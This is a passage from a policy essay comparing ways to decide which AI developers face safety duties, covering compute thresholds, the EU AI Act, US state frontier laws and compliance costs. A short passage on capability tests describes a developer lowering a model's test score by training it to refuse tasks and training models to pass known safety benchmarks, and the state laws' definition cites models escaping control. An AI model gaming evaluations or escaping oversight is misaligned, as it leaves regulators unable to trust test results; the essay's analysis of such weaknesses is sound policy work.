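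The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the open version is below even the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model, although Qureshi and colleagues claim it is well above that level.

Training ESM3 with more compute would not put it in the upper tier, and neither would lowering the systemic threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²². A model has to be general-purpose before it can be systemic, and ESM3 generates proteins, not the language, images or video listed in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines also give a model of physical systems as an example of something too narrow to count as general-purpose.

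Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could designate ESM3 without changing the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and the Act refers only to "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, which might be enough if generality within biology counts. A recital lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and the annex on designation mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. If the Commission treated ESM3 as general-purpose, it could then use its power to designate a model below the compute threshold.

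Qureshi and colleagues' best evidence is the reference to biological sequences, which would be odd to include if no biological model could ever qualify. But the Commission would still have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider could reasonably answer that a model that can't write a sentence doesn't meet that standard. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can be systemic without being general-purpose. This would take longer but fits the problem better, since the worry about ESM3 is what it can do in one field.

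Regulators can also set a threshold for a particular field. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest ESM3 model used about ten times that lower figure. The open version, by the calculation above, used about one-fifteenth of it, so the order would not have covered the version that is easiest to misuse.

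### How many models are above the line

The safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. That assumption was still reasonable in the middle of 2025. Epoch AI's list, which runs to that point, has 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but they came from only twelve developers, some of which may not offer them in the EU. OpenAI had eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five.

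The count is uncertain. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and it regards only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers published too little, it often inferred compute from test results. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. So compute is easy to measure for a developer or the company that owns the chips, but not for a regulator who has only the finished model.

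Six of the listed models are within 30% of the threshold, the margin of error the Commission allows in providers' own estimates. An honest provider could therefore estimate that one of these models is above the threshold or below it.

The number of models above compute thresholds is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The first model to pass that level was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The forecast extrapolates from investment, chip prices, the length of training runs, and the number of models released near the frontier.

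| Start of year | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These figures cover only publicly known, notable models, and count all versions built on one main training run as a single model. In the middle scenario, developers would add about 200 models in three years, or nearly 70 a year. At the rate assumed earlier, with 40 officials properly examining 40 models a year, the AI Office would fall behind even if the EU raised its threshold tenfold.

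Whether the threshold catches these models needlessly depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, it soon becomes much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3's training compute was already 46 times the threshold. A provider that trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today is unlikely to be near the frontier.

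If the threshold is meant to identify models that can do serious harm, the case for raising it is much weaker. Training methods have improved, so 10²⁵ FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did in 2023. A model that falls behind the frontier also becomes safer only if its likely targets have strengthened their defences.

Even with this growth, a systemic threshold covers far fewer models than a universal rule would. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about ten times as many as it listed above 10²⁵.

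### The dispute over raising the EU's figure

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). CCIA, a trade association that represents large technology companies, also favoured a higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the two models it lists from Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have excluded both, along with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

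Some support came from people with no such interest. Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, backed revising the threshold together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk, so they presumably wanted a procedure that providers could use in practice. A higher threshold might make sense to someone worried about extreme risks if it lets officials spend more time on the most dangerous models.

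The Commission itself can change the compute threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. In spring 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

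The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold, which Ansari still gave as 10²⁵ FLOP in September 2026. In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with technical change (Arab48, 2026).

The delay is easier to understand given that there are good arguments both for lowering the threshold and for raising it. Heim and Koessler observe that better training methods are a reason to lower it, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. Reasons to raise it include cheaper computation, which brings smaller firms over the threshold, and evidence that models just above it are fairly safe.

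Raising the threshold once would only help for a while. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, or tenfold in about eighteen months. At that rate, if the Commission raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the new threshold would be as far below the leading models eighteen months later as the old one was on the day of the change.

Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released in a given year, so that it adjusts automatically. If developers released 160 notable models and the law covered the top 5%, eight would need assessment. This keeps the work manageable, but developers would have to guess what their rivals were about to release to know whether the law would apply to them, and models would drop out of the regime without becoming any safer.

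### The thresholds at 10²⁶

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The writing aid, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall below all of these higher thresholds.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological-sequence models | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
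| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, commission audits, be able to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and manage safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |

Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. A government that only wants to know which large models exist could reasonably set a lower threshold than one that demands an assessment. Yet the EU requires a full assessment from 10²⁵, whereas the American order mainly required developers to report and applied only above 10²⁶. South Korea's duties are closer to the EU's, but it uses the American threshold.

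SB 1047, a bill the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million. The amount of computation needed to meet that condition would have risen automatically as computing prices fell. On Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024. They cite an estimate that the computation available for a dollar doubles every 2.1 years, so by late 2026 the same sum would buy about twice as much, and a developer could train a model with well over 10²⁶ operations without the bill applying.

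Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

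The ESM3 case partly supports the objection about small models, but it is a reason to cover more models while still covering the large ones. The objection about settings is right for the screening tool but much less convincing for a model that can break into networks, whatever its stated purpose. A legislature could meet both objections by adding rules for small specialised models and for high-risk uses, which would make the law considerably broader than the one Newsom rejected.

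A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, though its heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue. He evidently accepted compute as a starting point, even if he doubted that it measures danger well.

### Reach, capability and safety benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has studied three other measures: how widely people use a model, what it can do, and how it performs on safety benchmarks.

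Reach is a good measure of how many people a common fault could affect, but Heim and Koessler point out that it is unknown before release. It is also easy to manipulate, since a provider could sell through a few intermediaries and count each as one customer. The developer of an open-weight model may not even know how many people run it.

Capability is much closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, and there would be little reason to use compute if testers could measure capability cheaply and reliably. They can't yet do so for every model. Results depend on the tools and time the model gets, and on how hard the testers try. A developer could also lower a model's score on purpose, which is harder to do with compute. Suppose the law covers any model that completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model can complete 80%. If its developer trains it to refuse half of the tasks it can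 complete, it scores 40% and the law no longer applies, but a customer who gets around the refusals has the same capability as before.

Tests can also overrate a model. If the test questions were in the training data, a mediocre model may score well by remembering the answers, and its provider would face an unnecessary assessment. Keeping the questions secret helps with both problems, but officials would then have to write new ones as models improve.

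Safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses to help with a weapon. A developer can train a model to pass a known benchmark without making it refuse similar requests that are worded differently. A good score is also a poor reason to exempt an open-weight model, since Ansari finds that further training can remove its safeguards. These benchmarks are more useful for checking whether a provider's precautions work than for choosing which providers need to take precautions.

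Heim and Koessler would supplement compute with capability tests to find the strongest models and user numbers to find the most widely used. Regulators could use compute to decide who must run the tests, then use the results to decide what happens next. Compute is easy to apply as a first filter, but this approach still misses models that never reach the compute threshold. The law needs another way to cover them, such as a lower threshold for biological models or a power to designate individual models.

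Hooker suggests a single risk index made up of several measures, but it is difficult to decide how to combine them. ESM3 would score close to zero on writing, mathematics and programming, and very high on protein design. An average over ten fields would make it look like one of the least capable models on the market. An index would have to count a model's most dangerous capability on its own, however poor the model is at everything else.

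## Choosing by the size of the developer

A compute threshold may need revising whenever developers change how they train models. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised the Texas bill HB 1709 for burdening ordinary employers. They would avoid both problems by placing the regulatory duty on the companies that build the most capable models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The phrase roughly means training advanced models on broad data so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could choose another sum or count only spending on computing. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American firms were at this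 level.

The law would then regulate the company's conduct as a whole, including how it trains, tests, guards and deploys its models. The proposal leaves open how strict the law should be, from only requiring the company to disclose its riskiest activities to having officials inspect it as constantly as they inspect a nuclear power plant. It does not deal with narrow tools, such as those that process insurance claims, so a tool that screens job applicants would still need its own rules.

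### Why they would regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reason is that companies change more slowly than models. A legislator with no technical training can follow which firms spend the most on AI, but will struggle to keep up with which training method matters this year.

A rule about models also has to define what counts as a new model. If the provider of the writing aid adjusts it every fortnight, a law requiring a report on each new model must specify which of the 26 versions a year count. Under a company-wide duty, the provider would report at regular intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its models, and would also report big decisions made in between. Someone would still have to judge what is major, but the duty to report would not depend on whether the provider called a change an update or a new model.

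Another reason is that some risks do not belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model. Assessing the company's models would not reveal this risk, because they would be as safe as before. Risks can also come from combining models. A company might have one model that can work on its own for days but has no secret knowledge about pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass an assessment that the two together would fail.

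These examples are good reasons to regulate more than models, but they do not show that size should be the trigger. A small firm can also lose a training method to a spy, perhaps more easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that what triggers regulation and what it covers are separate choices. They think a sensible intermediate step could be a law that applies to any developer that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations, and then regulates everything risky that the developer does.

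A spending test also exempts small firms and saves officials' time. A start-up with a budget of $30 million would know that it was exempt without hiring a lawyer. Unlike a test based on dangerous capabilities, a spending test gives developers no reason to avoid looking for such capabilities, because what they find doesn't change how much they spend.

Spending can be hard to measure, though. A researcher may divide her time between a language model and an advertising system, and a data centre may serve both research and customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about compute, such as whether to count failed training runs. The choice of accounting method matters mainly for companies near the threshold, since one that spends $8 billion is covered under almost any method.

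A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the limit. Supporters of a size limit reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms involved.

### The comparison with banks and drugs

American regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, with requirements that depend partly on size, but they approve medicines product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to what can happen after a sale. A bank account that was safe last month can become risky if the bank starts lending recklessly, while a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later. Drug development is also slow, and the process changes little from year to year.

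An AI model that runs on its developer's own servers is more like the bank account. The developer can change its instructions, loosen a filter or connect it to a new tool at any time, so a customer who tested it on Monday may be using a different product on Tuesday. Continuous supervision of the company therefore makes sense.

An open-weight model is more like the drug because the developer cannot recall or change downloaded copies. The comparison therefore supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach for online services, but it supports assessing the model itself when the developer plans to publish the weights.

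Choosing by developer size also works better for some harms than for others. Size matters when a widely used model has a fault, as it does when a bank fails. But if a model helps someone shut down a power grid, the damage doesn't depend on the developer's budget. Even in finance, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, laws on particular products, such as consumer protection rules, supplement the supervision of institutions.

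### What the California report advised

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published the following June. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing its threshold. It mentions training compute and the number of users as possible measures, and disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as policies that might need a threshold.

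On this view, no single measure is right for every duty. The number of users is a sensible basis for requiring incident reports but a poor one for requiring tests before release. Revenue is a good indicator of whether a company can afford an outside auditor, but a weak one of how dangerous its models are. A legislature that wants to have dangerous models audited without bankrupting any company therefore has a reason to combine criteria for the model with criteria for the company.

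Bommasani and colleagues also advise lawmakers to provide a way of revising thresholds, and of replacing the measure itself if it stops working.

### How three states combine the tests

California, New York and Illinois all use both training compute and revenue to determine a developer's duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one core template. A company that trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has a few light duties. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more.

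The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
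| Revenue test for the upper tier | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish the same facts; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish the same facts; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Further duties of large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, and file a statement of ownership and contacts | The same as New York |
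| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Became law | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026, as amended | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the date of California's law, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the day it took effect. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and later replaced the text. LegiPlex (2026) gives the date of the replacement, and BillTrack50 (2026) gives the date it takes effect. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates for Illinois.

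California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count of operations, which avoids one weakness of counting only the main training run. The two states also seem to avoid covering firms that merely adapt a model, because they define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The software firm in the hiring example would be far below the threshold, even if it fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

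A frontier developer with lower revenue has to publish documentation that would fit on a page: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. These developers also face little threat of punishment, because in all three laws the main civil penalty for failing to publish a document or report an incident applies only to large frontier developers.

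Large developers must do something closer to self-assessment. Their framework must explain how they identify dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks, and they must follow it. When they release a frontier model, they publish summaries of their assessments under the framework and the results. The laws do not specify any test or pass mark, so developers largely choose their own.

The examination also covers only "catastrophic risks", meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk that a model marks down job applicants with career gaps falls outside this definition, however large the developer.

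Several duties concern the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. The framework has to cover internal governance and the risks of using models internally, including models the company never releases. EU law is unclear on that point. But the security requirement refers to unreleased model weights. A company that protected its weights but not its training methods might comply, although stolen methods are one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's leading examples.

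### Disclosure in two states, audits in one

Only Illinois requires an outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The delay was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, and a developer that used none could probably comply by saying so.

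The Illinois auditor may see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to try a model on 50 hacking tasks, the auditor can find out whether anyone did so. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the test or to say whether the 50 tasks were too easy, so the audit is not an independent assessment of the model. It is still a valuable check on the company's honesty and diligence, because a reader of a published summary cannot tell if a test was skipped.

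From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The gap probably matters little, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

### A small firm that matches the frontier

A firm could spend $150 million a year, earn $20 million, and train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations that performs as well as the leading ones. It would spend far less than Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion. Its model would also fall below the three states' compute threshold, so the firm would not even have to publish the page of basic facts. If it offered the model in Europe, the AI Act would presume systemic risk. If it used twice the compute, it would be a frontier developer under the three states' laws, but not a large one, and would still have no duty to assess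 catastrophic risks.

The example is plausible. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chip time for this run would have cost only about $40 million. Leading developers also spend heavily on experiments, but a firm can skip many of them if it copies published methods or distils a rival's model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they have no very good answer. California's legislature similarly conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

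Until then, the exemption depends on the most dangerous models remaining expensive to build, and on other developers staying far enough behind the leaders for legislators to have time to react. The second assumption seems weaker, since New York's amended law will take effect about nine months after it was enacted, and the audits in Illinois will start about eighteen months after enactment.

### A large firm with a harmless small model

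A company might spend $5 billion a year on frontier research and also release a small model that only transcribes speech. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover the company, but the release need not create extra work, because transcription is neither a major new capability nor a serious danger. The state laws would not add work either, because the framework and reports they require apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A size-based rule would be wasteful only if legislators required a full assessment of everything a large company released.

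Revenue alone would be a worse trigger. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales might train a small model to answer customers' questions about deliveries. Its revenue would put it among the largest companies under the law, although it does nothing near the frontier. The states would exclude it with their compute test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would do so by counting only money spent on frontier research.

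Small models are not always harmless, however. OpenAI's o1-mini was strong at mathematics and programming, but it probably took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A state law with that threshold would not require a report on such a model, even from a company that plainly had the money and staff to write one. The entity-based approach handles this case better than the state laws that borrow from it, because a duty to report important capabilities in any of the company's models would cover it.

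### A foreign developer that gives its models away

The hardest case is a laboratory abroad that spends $1.2 billion of an investor's money each year, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and lets anyone download it. The laboratory passes the spending test but earns only $10 million. Even if millions of people used the model, the states would put the laboratory in their lower tier because they go by revenue, which is a poor measure of influence for a developer that doesn't charge.

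An American start-up that had raised billions and sold nothing would be treated the same way. Revenue also lags behind growth. A company that first earned more than $500 million in 2028 would enter the upper tier in January 2029, and in Illinois its duty to hire an auditor would begin about three months later. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would usually cover such a company sooner because it counts planned spending.

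If a large company controls the foreign laboratory, the states count that company's revenue too. But the compute test may still exclude the model. Bommasani and colleagues named QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the frontier models of March 2025. By the usual formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens

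That is 520 trillion tokens, about fourteen times the 36 trillion used for one of the models in the Commission's guidelines. Six months after that list, California adopted a legal definition of "frontier model" that almost certainly excluded QwQ-32B.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever it is based. Enforcement is less certain, because a state attorney general would have to collect a penalty from a company that might have no office or assets in the country. Copies of the model would also remain in circulation whatever the court decided.

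With a spending test, regulators also have to find out what a private foreign company spends. If the company releases its model's weights, the compute used for training may be easier to check, because anyone can count the parameters and the company may have published the amount of training data.

### Revising the tests and replacing the state laws

SB 53 follows the California report's advice on revision by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

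Revenue does well on all three criteria, at least for companies that publish accounts. Compute is predictable for the developer but hard for outsiders to check when the model is closed. Spending on frontier research is also predictable, but outsiders would have to trust how the company separates it from other spending. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have to pass them. If the number of models above 10²⁶ operations grows as Epoch AI projects, the compute test will exclude fewer developers each year, and the revenue test will increasingly determine which developers have serious duties.

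Congress may settle the matter first. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its main duties would apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft closely follows the state laws but also adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers.

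That addition matters because the draft federal law would pre-empt, or override, certain state laws for three years, and DLA Piper thinks these could include all three frontier laws. A developer that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations but earned too little would then be outside the federal rules and might lose its light state duties too. Small firms and foreign laboratories are the most likely to be in this position.

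Obernolte followed it in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also combines compute with the developer's size. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. By early October 2026, neither proposal had become law, and California's was the only one of the three state laws in effect.

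## Whether the cost of assessment favours the largest developers

A revenue test spares small firms a duty they might struggle to afford. Critics argue that without such an exemption, assessment would help the companies that lawmakers most want to control. Perault argues that a large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers to work on complicated rules but a start-up can't, so fewer companies would build models and customers would have less choice.

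The argument has four premises:

1. An assessment has a large fixed cost, meaning one that does not depend on how much the developer sells.
2. A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small firm than on a large one.
3. The rule applies to small firms.
4. The burden is heavy enough to keep some small firms out of the market, or to drive some out.

If all four premises are true, the rule entrenches the largest developers, because it costs their rivals more than it costs them. The first premise is plausible, since testing whether a model can break into a network takes about the same work whether the model has forty customers or forty million. The second is simple arithmetic. The third depends entirely on how lawmakers write the rule. The fourth depends on what an assessment costs and how close small firms are to giving up.

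### A €2 million assessment under three rules

Suppose, with invented figures, that assessing a model costs €2 million. A developer with annual revenue of €20 million would spend 10% of it on the assessment, while a developer with revenue of €20 billion would spend 0.01%. If every customer pays €100 a year, the small developer has 200,000 customers and would need another €10 from each to recover the cost, while the large developer would need one cent. The small developer probably can't raise its price by 10% when its rival has no reason to raise its own.

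Which developers pay for assessment depends on what triggers it. The revenue trigger in the table is €500 million, the same number that the three American state laws use in dollars.

| Rule | Small developer, small model | Small developer, model above the compute threshold | Large developer, model above the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess every model | €2 million (10% of revenue) | €2 million (10%) | €2 million (0.01%) |
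| Assess only systemic models | Nothing | €2 million (10%) | €2 million (0.01%) |
| Assess only large developers' models | Nothing | Nothing | €2 million (0.01%) |

The third premise is false under the revenue trigger, because the large developer pays for assessment and its small rivals do not. The cost therefore gives the rivals a slight advantage, and it would still favour them if an assessment cost €200 million. The cost argument is therefore mainly an argument against assessing every model, and people who use it against a rule confined to the largest developers need some other reason.

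A systemic-only rule falls between the two. It spares most small developers, but a compute threshold does not measure the size of a company. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chip time for a training run at the EU's threshold costs about $7 million, which a firm with €20 million in revenue and patient investors could perhaps afford. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that the AI Act's added compliance costs make models less competitive if they exceed the threshold but are much smaller than the best-known ones. The third premise is true for the developers of those models.

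In the universal case, the small developer's burden as a share of revenue is a thousand times the large one's. But the effect on entry depends on the amount each developer has to pay, and the ratio would be the same if the law only required each to file a €50 form. If documentation cost €30,000, the small developer would spend 0.15% of its revenue on it, which is unlikely to put it out of business. A universal duty to document models can therefore take a larger share of a small developer's revenue without entrenching the large developers.

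### When a challenger crosses the line

Exempting small firms creates a different problem, because a firm that grows just past the threshold can end up with less profit. Suppose a developer keeps 20% of each additional euro of revenue as profit and must pay €2 million for an assessment once its revenue passes €500 million. It needs another €10 million of revenue to recover that cost, so with revenue between €500 million and €510 million it would make less profit than if it had stayed just under the threshold.

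A company growing by 50% a year would get through that range in two or three weeks, so it would have little reason to hold back. But if an assessment cost €50 million, the range would extend to €750 million and the same company would need a year to get through it. The incentive to stay small therefore depends on how large the jump in cost is relative to how fast the company is growing.

The jump in cost is relatively larger at a compute threshold. A developer planning a run slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP would pay €2 million on top of roughly $7 million for chip time. It could avoid this by cutting the run by a few per cent, and its model would be almost as good, so competition would suffer little. The harm is greater if a developer that would have trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to challenge the leading models stops at 10²⁵ instead. The large developers then face a weaker rival, which would not appear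 in any survey of compliance costs because it never paid for an assessment.

Lawmakers can reduce the jump in duties at the threshold by phasing them in as a developer grows, starting with documentation, then adding self-assessment and later an outside audit. Raising the threshold is simpler but only changes which firms are near it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the Act's simplified compliance rules for small firms to somewhat larger ones, known as small mid-caps.

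### Estimates of the real cost

Most claims about the cost of assessing foundation models come without a figure, but The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives an estimate. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, published it shortly before negotiators settled the AI Act. It priced the European Parliament's Article 28b because this was the most demanding version under discussion. Article 28b would have required assessment of every foundation model, but it never became law.

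For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months to evaluate the model. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year each, and two would be specialist testers on about €425,000 each. Their pay for the three months would come to roughly €362,500. Evaluation by an outside body would add about €101,000, and documentation and a quality management system another €360,000. For larger models, it assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen internal evaluation by a third.

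| Training compute | Investment in the model | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | 0.07% |

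The Future Society concludes that these costs are negligible, but its figures also support the first premise of the entrenchment argument. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, investment grows 33-fold, while the cost of compliance rises by only about 70%. The cost is mostly fixed, so it falls as a share of investment as the model gets bigger.

The shares also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society assumed that the developer buys its chips, for about €135 million in the case of a 10²⁵ FLOP model, although the developer could reuse them for the next model. If the developer instead rents chips at Heim and Koessler's price, the rental bill is $7 million, and the compliance cost of nearly €1 million is about 14% of that (treating a dollar as a euro). This comparison leaves out salaries and all other spending, so the true share for a developer that rents is between 0.42%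 and 14%.

Staff costs have an even larger effect for small developers. The analysis uses a wage bill of €41 million for every developer, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. Based on The Future Society's hardware and energy costs, a laboratory with a wage bill of €2 million that trained a model with 10²³ FLOP would invest about €3.9 million. If compliance cost €700,000, slightly less than for the 10²⁴ FLOP model, that would be about 18% of its investment. A universal rule would apply to this laboratory, and the cost would probably not be negligible for it.

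Some of the other assumptions make the estimate too high. It uses San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society puts at two or three times European levels, and it assumes that the developer fails its first outside evaluation and pays for a second. But the estimate covers only evaluation, documentation and quality management. It leaves out the cost of cleaning the training data or fixing any problems the tests reveal, and it assumes that the developer already has a team of testers, which a new laboratory may not have.

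The baseline duties that became law should cost much less than €360,000, because they don't include the quality management system that accounts for most of that figure. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which The Future Society cites, estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk AI system would cost €20,000 to €30,000. A general-purpose model may take more work to document, and a copyright policy costs extra, but judging by that estimate, most firms that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the baseline duties.

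Good public figures on the cost of the Code's safety chapter and the Illinois audits are hard to find. The Code is more specific than Article 28b about the risks a provider must examine, so its safety chapter could easily cost more than The Future Society estimated. This hardly matters for a leading developer. If the true cost at 10²⁶ FLOP were ten times the estimate, it would be €14 million, or about 0.7% of the investment, while OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2025 was roughly $1 million an hour.

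Developers also risk being fined. The AI Act's maximum fine is never lower than €15 million, so the developer with revenue of €20 million could in theory lose 75% of it, against 3% for the one with €20 billion. The Commission would presumably fine a small firm much less, but a prospective investor can't be sure of that.

### Starting with cheap tests

A regulator can reduce the fixed cost by not requiring every provider to run every test. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out how a regulator could do this under the EU's principle of proportionality, which binds the Commission when it enforces the AI Act. Several of them work for the AI Office, although the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

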